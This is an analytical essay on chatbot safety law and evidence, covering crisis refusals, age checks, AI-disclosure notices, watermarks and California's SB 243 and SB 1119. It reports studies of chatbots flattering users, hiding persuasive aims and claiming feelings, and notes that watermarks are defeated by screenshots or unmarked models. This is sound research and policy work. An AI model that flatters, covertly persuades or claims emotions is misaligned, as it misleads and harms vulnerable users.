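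In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user felt ashamed when the chatbot refused to continue. Another became angry and sad and felt he was "losing a friend", but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help and wished he had listened earlier.

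The survey participants rated the effects of various refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07, almost exactly neutral, for the long-term effect. Most participants judged written scenarios, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. The researchers took the scenarios from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. This is decent evidence that a refusal can hurt someone's feelings, but it can't establish whether refusals make suicide more likely.

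People at greater risk of suicide may also be less willing to accept referral to a helpline or a person. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a message about suicide. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 21.8% and the last choice of 24.8%. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year strongly preferred helplines and human contact to continued conversation, but this preference almost disappeared among those with several signs of risk. These rankings don't establish which reply is safest, but a safeguard can't protect people if it makes them stop using the chatbot.

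An operator can have its chatbot withhold dangerous information without ending the conversation. Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot acknowledge the person's distress, explain that it is refusing because of its own rules, and help plan the next step, perhaps by drafting a message to a friend. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to a blunt refusal or a gentler one that withholds the same information, then checking who contacted another person. The gentler version would cost the operator little, though it might keep some people talking to the chatbot when they should be calling someone.

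### Time limits

A daily time limit might work because chatbots tend to behave worse in long conversations, and because people in one trial became slightly less lonely after giving up AI assistants for two weeks. Neither result measures the effect of a limit, and a user who reaches the limit can open a different chatbot.

The two-hour daily limit for children in California's SB 1119 should inconvenience few of them, since teenagers' average use of ChatGPT is far below that. It would mostly affect heavy users, some of whom will be in distress when the chat stops. Allowing a short crisis conversation past the limit, and then helping the user reach a person, would avoid cutting these users off without help. Reminders to take a break are gentler but easier to ignore.

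### Mistakes about age

Special rules for minors work only if the operator knows who is a minor. JCOTS distinguishes between asking users for a birth date, estimating their age from their behaviour, and checking a document such as a driving licence. Users can easily lie about their birth date. Brewster and colleagues counted a typed birth date as a standard age check, and still found that only nine of the 25 chatbots they tested had any such check.

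OpenAI's age prediction wrongly classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would not get the teenage safeguards. OpenAI may have improved the system since. Sherwood News, citing the same report, says the errors worried staff because the company was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has postponed that feature.

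ChatGPT's age detection also makes the opposite mistake, classifying adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and had to prove their age to get out. This can happen even to longtime users of the adult version, because OpenAI updates its predictions. The sources give no rate for these errors, but if ChatGPT has 1.1 billion adult users a week, misclassifying 1% of them would put 11 million adults in the teenage version.

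False alarms are still a smaller problem in age estimation than in crisis detection, because minors are much more common than people planning suicide. The system would correctly identify 88 million minors, and with the same 1% error rate for adults, about 89% of the accounts it classed as under 18 would belong to minors. An operator can make mistakes less dangerous by giving adults most of the same protection. A 15-year-old mistaken for a 30-year-old would lose the parental alerts and the stricter content rules, but would still have a crisis protocol.

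## Whether it helps to say that content comes from a machine

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine costs an operator much less than reviewing conversations or checking ages, and it stops nobody from using the chatbot. Legislators have therefore taken to it quickly, but their laws often bundle three measures that work in different ways:

- A chatbot notice tells a user, at the start of a chat or at intervals, that no human is writing. It could protect someone who would otherwise take a chatbot on a dating site for a real woman.
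- A label tells the audience of a published text, picture or recording that AI made it. It could protect a voter who sees a fake video of a candidate.
- A watermark or signed record of origin is information in the content that software can read. It could help a social network find AI-made pictures, or help an investigator trace one to the product that made it.

Much of the harm on record would happen even if the content were labelled as machine-made. A sexualised picture of a real woman humiliates her with or without a label, and a voter given the wrong deadline still needs the correct one. The sleepless driver already knows he is talking to ChatGPT, so a label would add nothing.

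### Reminders during a chat

Since 5 November 2025, operators of AI companions in New York have had to tell every user at the start of each interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's narrower SB 243 requires a notice only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and three-hourly reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors, according to Levi, McTigue and Slawe's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law*. Few teenagers will ever see a three-hourly reminder, since hardly any use ChatGPT for three hours without stopping.

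People feel less close to a partner they believe is a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 university students answered increasingly personal questions and read a partner's prepared answers. Students who thought the partner was an AI rated their closeness at 3.72 on average, against 4.17 for those who thought it was human, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their answers were also about 8% shorter. But their closeness still grew by about one point during the exchange, compared with 1.2 points in the other group. The experiment compared disclosure with deception, so it supports a ban on chatbots that pretend to be human. It is weaker evidence for reminding people who already know they are talking to a machine. It also excluded anyone with mental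 health problems.

Most users of companion chatbots already know that they are talking to a machine, according to research reviewed in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). So did some of the people whom chatbots are said to have harmed most. The man in the Stanford chat logs who wanted to avenge his AI girlfriend can't have thought she was human. Allan Brooks knew that he was asking ChatGPT about his mathematics, but he needed to be told that the mathematics was wrong.

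In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a permanent banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." They had 2,610 people talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel, and instructed the model to treat the user's conduct as justified. Compared with no banner, the banner had no detectable effect on people's trust in the chatbot, their belief that they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise or make amends.

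Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. Both reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither measurably changed what people thought about the quarrel. A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error include a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The experiment also tested only a single short chat, and a reminder might affect people differently if they have been attached to a chatbot for months.

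Some researchers think that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper of February 2026 by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They argue that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken, and could also make an isolated person feel lonelier. In the worst case, someone who hears that a companion does not exist in this reality might want to leave this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and expressed such a wish in their final message.

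The argument about confiding is the weakest. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. The argument about distress doesn't have this problem, because a reminder of a painful fact can hurt even if the fact isn't news. But one message can't establish that a reminder would cause distress, and the paper reports no experiment comparing users who received reminders with users who didn't.

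Experts also disagree about when to give reminders. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, recommends them particularly after emotionally intense exchanges, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, suggests giving them during such exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be most dangerous at those moments. A company could settle much of this disagreement by varying the timing at random and asking users about distress and dependence some weeks later. Until someone does, it seems unwise for a law to require reminders during conversations about suicide.

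The wording also matters, because a user can know that a companion is software and still believe that it has feelings. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), many of the Replika users interviewed attributed sentience or personhood to their chatbots. According to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), New York requires a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which at least addresses that belief, unlike California's reminder that the chatbot is not human. Neither notice will achieve much if the chatbot writes a minute later that it loves the user, so training the model not to claim feelings would probably do more.

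A less intrusive rule would require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes this and tests models under various instructions, including one to play a woman called Jane and one never to reveal being an AI. It concludes that making models disclose reliably in all these situations is still a technical challenge. The rule would help users who are in doubt without interrupting anyone else, but it would not help those who never think to ask.

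### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

One kind of disclosure has clearly reduced a chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions.

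| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label had no detectable effect, even though nearly everyone noticed it, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Of the people without a label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

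Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the instructions worked because people learned something new from them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the warnings about flattery were presumably new to many people too and had no measurable effect on their judgement. Perhaps people find it easier to resist a stranger's campaign than a flattering account of their own behaviour. Or perhaps "may agree with you" is too vague, and a banner that quoted GPT-4o's real instruction to take the user's side would have worked better, which would be inexpensive to test.

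The experiment used issues on which people were fairly easy to persuade, and the effect may wear off once people have seen many such notices. Disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favour stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has good reason to describe its aims as blandly as possible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

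### Labels on published content

People can usually tell when they are chatting with a machine, but a photograph on a social network gives fewer clues that a machine made it. Labels could therefore be more useful on such photographs, and the experiments on chatbots don't settle whether they are.

The evidence on written content is mixed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which labelling a persuasive message as AI-made did not make it less persuasive. In a 2024 experiment, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people believed news headlines less when they were labelled as AI-made, whether the headlines were true or false. Such a label does not help readers tell truth from falsehood, and it can make them distrust an honest writer who used a chatbot to tidy up the grammar.

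Disclaimers can even increase trust. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A banner at the top of the page had no more influence than no disclaimer, perhaps because people have learned to ignore such banners. According to PPC Land, Meta has warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Meta would benefit from fewer duties, but the evidence supports its warning.

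Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled material. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. AI labels might have a similar effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 political advertisements are AI-made and 31 of those carry a label. Of the 969 without a label, 69 are AI-made, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all the advertisements. A viewer who takes a missing label as proof that an advertisement is real would be worse off than one who had never heard of labels.

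### Watermarks and signed records

A text watermark makes some of the model's word choices slightly more common. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into green and red tokens, in this example two equal halves. The division looks random and changes from token to token. The software then multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by a fixed factor. If the green tokens had a combined 50% chance of being chosen, a factor of 2.33 raises it to 70%. Readers usually notice nothing, because both halves tend to contain a good next word.

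Anyone with the key can work out which tokens are green and count them. For a text with n tokens, of which G are green, the test is:

z = (G − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between a text's count of green tokens and the expected half. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, and a watermarked text about 140, which gives a z-score of 5.7. An unmarked text has about a 1 in 130 million chance of reaching 140.

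The test is much weaker for short passages. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is still 70%, but about 6% of unmarked passages would reach that share by chance. Editing also weakens the test. If a rewrite leaves only half of the 200 tokens with their original bias, the expected number of green tokens falls to 120, which about one in 350 unmarked texts would reach. A social network that used 120 as its threshold for a million posts written by people would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of them. Predictable text is also hard to mark, because a model that is almost certain of the next token will produce it whatever its colour. A short answer giving the date of an election, right or wrong, would carry hardly any watermark.

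A watermark also works only if the model's operator adds it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it without watermarking, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Larger companies are beginning to cooperate. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has partnered with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others on AI transparency, and that its own tools include SynthID, a watermarking system. Watermarking by these companies would cover much ordinary content, but a determined forger can choose a model that doesn't add a watermark.

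A signed record of origin, such as one that follows the industry's C2PA standard, identifies the product or camera that made a file. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Other software can then check the signature and detect later changes. Somebody who wants to deceive can take a screenshot, which won't contain the record. Signed records are therefore probably more useful for helping honest people, such as a photographer who needs to prove that a picture is real, than for catching liars.

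### The rules in Europe, California and China

The EU, California and China have disclosure laws that differ in which content they cover and who has to act. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In California, an October 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942 of 2024) from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for social networks and camera makers. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025.

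| | EU, Article 50 | California, AI Transparency Act | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Metadata of generated files |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Provider must offer users the option | Content that could confuse or mislead the public |
| Social networks | No separate duty in Article 50 | Must show records of origin from 1 January 2027 | Must check for marks and label suspected AI content |
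| Private individuals | Exempt from labelling | No labelling duty | Must declare AI content that they post |

Article 50 also requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly. The article's exemption for private individuals may matter more. Article 50 doesn't require someone who makes a deepfake of a former partner and posts it for no commercial purpose to label it, though the company whose system made it must still mark the file. A hidden mark can't replace a label, because people must be able to recognise a deepfake without special tools. The labelling rule for text also has a large exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, a publisher doesn't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility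 for it.

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. Signatories agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool for detecting them, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

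California's act applies to systems with more than a million monthly users, but it leaves out text, which is most of what a chatbot produces. China's rules are the broadest as written, but users can obtain content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record.

### Political advertisements in 2026

American campaigns offer a good test of how often people label AI content in practice. By 4 September 2026, researchers had identified at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, on which campaigns and other groups had spent almost $80 million. Of these advertisements, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In May, when the project had found only 33, about half had a disclaimer (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date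 Total Approaches $2 Billion*). If the September list includes those 33, roughly 73% of the newer advertisements had no disclaimer.

The true share without a disclaimer is probably even higher, because the project finds some advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers and so is more likely to miss those that lack one. But many of these advertisements could legally omit a disclaimer, since no federal law requires one. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, but many of these laws cover only deepfakes. Also, not every AI-made advertisement misleads people, since a campaign may only have wanted a cheap picture of a factory.

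The count shows that most campaigns don't label AI content voluntarily. It is much weaker evidence of whether they obey laws that require labels. Testing that would mean comparing similar advertisements in states with and without such laws. Enforcement has at least begun. In July, OPB (2026) reported that Oregon was investigating congressional candidate Jonathan Lockwood over AI videos he had posted during the Republican primary. He had already lost, so even a quick penalty would have come too late for the voters who saw the videos.

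### Disclosure to regulators and researchers

A company can also disclose information to people whose job is to find faults. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish the figures. An official who sees an unusually low number could ask whether a company's crisis detection works, though the figures won't help a user decide whether to believe a particular reply. Incident reports and audits are also meant to help officials find faults.

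Fraser and colleagues treat these duties separately from measures aimed at users, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. They consider OpenAI's policies on unhealthy relationships with chatbots the best in the world but find that the company offers little accountability. An outside inspector who could read system prompts and a sample of conversations could check whether a companion chatbot has instructions to keep people talking, which users would not learn from a banner. The experiments in which banners changed nothing are therefore not an argument against reporting to regulators, since a report can be useful even if no user reads it, provided that the regulator has the staff to read it and the power to order a correction.

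## What the laws require and whether they can be enforced

A chatbot rule is workable if an inspector can check whether a company follows it without guessing how a conversation affected somebody. Quite a few rules already in force meet this standard, but some of the easiest to check, such as requiring a reminder every three hours, also have the least evidence behind them.

Fraser and colleagues sort the duties in chatbot laws into three groups. Some are meant to block harmful output or keep children away from it, some to limit unhealthy attachment, and some to hold companies accountable through risk assessments, reports and audits. In April 2026 they compared the rules in Australia, California and New York with OpenAI's own policies and found that none of them combined all three well. California has since passed a second law intended to combine all three.

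### California's first law

SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition doesn't depend on how the company markets the system, so the law appears to cover ChatGPT.

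The operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When it knows a user is a minor, it must also issue the reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

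The leading companies were already doing most of what the crisis duty spells out. In Nepal and colleagues' test, leading chatbots differed in how they responded after a user declined outside help, and SB 243 gives no instructions for that. Another weakness is that the duties to minors apply only when a company knows a user is a minor, so a company that never finds out its users' ages doesn't have to meet them.

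### Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The Senate had passed it 39–0 in May, but the Assembly amended it on 17 and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The signed text is weaker in several ways than the version the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, but stricter about romance.

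| Provision | Bill in July 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | First by 1 January 2029, then every two years |
| Who sees the audit | Attorney general gets the full report, approved researchers get combined data | Attorney general gets a summary, the public a shorter one |
| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | One of two permitted responses to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
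| Flattery | Measures to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
| Romantic talk | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against expressing or simulating romantic interest |
| Damages for an injured child | Actual and punitive | Actual only |

Judging by CalMatters' (2026) successive summaries, for part of August the bill also contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. Fraser and colleagues recommend a broad duty of care because a list of specific harms always leaves something out. Part of the idea survived in the requirement that an operator assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reasonably reduce any it finds. But a child can't sue over a bad risk assessment, and the operator doesn't have to reduce risks it fails to find.

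SB 1119 addresses companies that avoid learning users' ages by requiring operators to either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Few will treat everyone as a child, since adults would face children's time limits until they proved their age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that phones and computers will collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, then send each app a signal with one of four age brackets. The signal contains no name or document, which answers much of the objection that age checks threaten anonymity, but it will be wrong whenever a child borrows a parent's tablet. For websites, where there may be no signal, draft regulations would reject a typed birth date and allow facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic checks that reveal only whether the user is a minor.

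An operator that keeps minors out avoids most of the other duties. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, overstates this exemption by reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't accept users under 18. Anthropic will still have to determine users' ages and publish an explanation of how it does so.

For the children who remain, the law sets defaults that only a parent can change. It keeps the bill's limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, turns off push notifications, and stops the chatbot from using earlier conversations in later ones. An operator may turn this memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if it adds controls against reinforcing risky topics. If the sleepless driver were 15, the memory rule might have made things worse for him, since a new chat would not include his remarks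 about two nights without sleep. But the law doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory, so a company may keep those remarks, though it doesn't have to.

The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain replies, including claims that the chatbot is sentient or feels emotion, claims that it has a special understanding of the child, encouragement to rely on it for emotional support, and advice to hide its use from parents. These rules address what went wrong in the Stanford chat logs much more directly than a break reminder does. However, an adult in Allan Brooks's position gets none of these protections.

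### Alerts, audits and penalties

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the final text, an operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to the 988 crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any alert. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if it can and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Allowing either response seems right to me because the law was written before anyone had tested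 which one saves more lives, but a parent who links an account may assume that an alert will always come.

SB 1119 gives existing companies until 2029 to complete their first audit. It contains two versions of the audit duty, both with this deadline, and the shorter version applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027. Newsom has signed AB 1405. A company that replaced its model every ten weeks, as Anthropic did this autumn, would release about ten models between one audit and the next. An extra audit is required before a major change if a risk assessment written by the company itself shows an increased risk to children.

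Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need an audit until 2032. The delay helps start-ups, whose trade group had complained about disproportionate costs. But it probably also applies to most makers of companion apps, and companion chatbots did far worse than general-purpose ones when Brewster and colleagues tested how they respond to teenagers in crisis.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently left the one-hour limit off for 100,000 Californian children would face a penalty of up to $500 million. If it negligently let its chatbot encourage one girl to starve herself, it would face up to $5,000 for that violation. The penalties therefore give companies a much stronger incentive to prevent faults that affect every user than to prevent a single conversation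 that does severe harm.

The rest of the enforcement has to come from private suits. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings, the required notices or the measures against harmful replies. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000. The family still has to show that the violation caused the harm, which is also the hardest part of existing lawsuits.

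SB 1119 appears to leave a six-month gap in the special duties to minors. It deletes the duties in SB 243, and nothing in its text delays the deletion beyond 1 January 2027, when it takes effect. The replacement duties start on 1 July. Unless the legislature fixes this, neither law will require break reminders for children during the gap. The crisis protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

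### Who supported the bill

OpenAI supported the law. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote that the law would "set the standard for AI youth safety", according to Forlini. A year earlier, the company had leaned towards a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its mode for teenagers already includes several of the required safeguards, so complying will cost OpenAI less than it will cost a competitor that has none. That may explain some of its enthusiasm, but one would also hope for such support from a company that had already built the safeguards.

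In July, two child advocacy groups, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective, said they would support the bill only if it borrowed from S 9051, a stricter bill that had just passed in New York and that builds on the language of the vetoed AB 1064. A teachers' union asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. The signed law restricts romance and claims of a special bond, but it still allows a chatbot to act like a friend. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed the July version as too prescriptive. The bill's text changed considerably between these groups' comments and the final vote.

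### The other states

Counts of state chatbot laws vary with the definition and the date. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) listed 11 states in June, and JCOTS counted 16 by the end of July. Some laws deal with only one problem. Tennessee's, for example, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

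Besides reminders, New York's law requires operators of AI companions to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Its maximum penalty of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, a serious sum for a small companion app but trivial for OpenAI.

The states agree most on the simplest measures. All the companion chatbot laws that MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares require reminders that the user is talking to AI and some form of crisis referral. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors, while several other states require them every three hours. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the referral requirement to threats against other people, which would matter in a case like Tumbler Ridge. Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. These additions are probably more useful than changing the reminder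 interval, because notices had little effect in experiments.

### Congress and preemption

Congress could override many of these laws. By August 2026 the House had passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, and a Senate committee had advanced four proposals of its own. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The GUARD Act would go further by keeping minors away from AI companions. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the CHATBOT Act, the family-accounts bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge.

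A federal law can set a minimum and let states add to it, or it can replace state rules, which is called preemption. A weak federal law that replaced state rules could cancel SB 1119 before its main duties take effect. Supporters of preemption rightly say that a small company can't easily follow sixteen different laws, but a strong federal minimum would also reduce that problem, because states would have less reason to write their own.

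In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the chatbot laws stay in force unless a judge blocks them or Congress overrides them. The order also called for a proposal to preempt such laws, with an exemption for child safety laws. If Congress took the same approach, SB 1119 would probably survive, but New York's protections for adults might not.

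### Rules in other countries

Australia relies on an industry-drafted code that a government regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approved and enforces. Fraser and colleagues consider it the most balanced of the systems they compared. The code covers services according to the harmful material they could produce, whether or not they offer companionship. Companies must assess the risk of their services producing such material. High-risk services must check ages and restrict access, while medium-risk services can choose between age checks and safeguards against the harmful output. Penalties can reach 49.9 million Australian dollars.

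The Australian code also applies to websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must make their customers agree to follow the code and must offer a way to complain. American chatbot laws mostly regulate the operator, so they do little to restrict someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. The Australian code covers slightly more, but it can't be used to recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fraser and colleagues think the code's main weakness is that it does little about unhealthy attachment.

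The EU regulates companion chatbots mainly through disclosure rules. However, its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material outright since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Compliance with the nudification ban is relatively easy to check because an inspector can submit a photograph of a consenting adult and look at the result.

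Britain's Online Safety Act gave Ofcom the power to investigate Grok's images because they appeared on a social network. The act is much less suited to private conversations with a chatbot. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that a human should take over a conversation when a user talks about suicide. The proposal resembles California's proposed PAUSE Act and would raise the same questions about false alarms and staffing.

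### One definition and three products

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so both depend heavily on that definition. Three hypothetical products show how it might apply.

Deskmate is an assistant for spreadsheets and reports that remembers earlier conversations. One customer talks to it every night about her divorce. California's law covers Deskmate because it can meet a social need and sustain a relationship, and because the state exempts only productivity tools that people use "only for" that work. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so Deskmate's maker could argue that New York's law doesn't apply. Fraser and colleagues think it is unclear whether that law covers ChatGPT, and they would resolve the doubt by including it.

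California exempts chatbots used only for customer service. Suppose a mattress shop's customer service chatbot has a cheerful personality, remembers what people bought and asks how they have been sleeping. If a lonely customer keeps coming back to chat and the chatbot chats back, the shop can no longer be sure that the exemption applies. IAPP's *A view from DC* predicts that Washington's similar definition will cover companies that use chatbots to build brand loyalty. The shop can probably protect itself by instructing its chatbot to discuss only mattresses.

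Blank is a free website without accounts or memory, but a single conversation can last all night. A 15-year-old spends six hours there discussing whether to go on living. Because nothing carries over to her next conversation, the operator could argue that Blank can't sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions" and that neither California law applies. The text doesn't define "interaction," so a judge might decide that each message counts as one. If not, the girl has no legal right to a crisis protocol, even though safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations like hers.

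The definition includes general-purpose assistants, as it should, but may miss a product that is at least as dangerous. Legislators could apply the crisis duty to every chatbot that holds open-ended conversations, and the rules on attachment only to those with memory. Colorado's new law already has a broader scope, since its age rules cover any publicly available conversational AI service.

### Exemptions

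A company can also ask legislators to exempt its product by name or by type. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in six states that closely resembled a law in Oregon. Five exempted chatbots inside another service, which could leave out popular chatbots from Meta and Google. Google publicly supported three of the bills and suggested changes to the one in Hawaii. The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't establish who wrote it. NPR later reported on Google's role in drafting state bills, which makes it more reasonable to suspect that Google was involved in these.

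There is a decent argument for exempting a shop's customer-service chatbot, but it fails for a chatbot built into a social network with millions of teenage users. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that Georgia's law covers embedded chatbots with no exemption, but this will also burden some harmless ones. SB 243's rule for video games is a better model, and an inspector could test it quickly. It exempts a game character only if the character can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct and can't keep up a conversation about anything outside the game.

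Some of the six bills also limited children's protections to users the company knew to be minors. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's, which the governor vetoed in June, covered only account holders, so a child who used a chatbot without an account would have had no extra protection. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that even Hawaii's wording could push companies into intrusive age checks. The gap in protection and the risk of intrusive checks are both reasonable concerns, and California's age signal is a fair attempt to address them.

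### What counts as reasonable

Many duties depend on the word "reasonable". For instance, Connecticut has required "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts since 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026). The phrase is vague, but a rule requiring perfect detection would be worse, because no company could obey it.

Courts can partly define the word by comparing companies. A prosecutor could use the gap between general-purpose and companion chatbots in Brewster and colleagues' test to argue that a better safeguard was available. Since a system prompt prevented most failures in Anthropic's test conversations about suicide, an operator that writes no such instructions would also need to explain why. Without regular comparisons of this kind, each case will depend on which expert witness the jury believes.

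Connecticut's wording is better than California's in one respect, because it requires companies to look for imminent threats. California's duty to respond to such a threat starts only when the operator "determines" that there is one, so a company that looks less carefully will have to act less often.

### Enforcement so far

There is very little compliance data, so nobody can yet say how much the new laws have changed what chatbots write. Washington's law starts in January 2027, operators don't have to send California their first yearly reports under SB 243 until July 2027, and the first SB 1119 audits may not arrive until 2029. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied mainly on older rules against misleading consumers.

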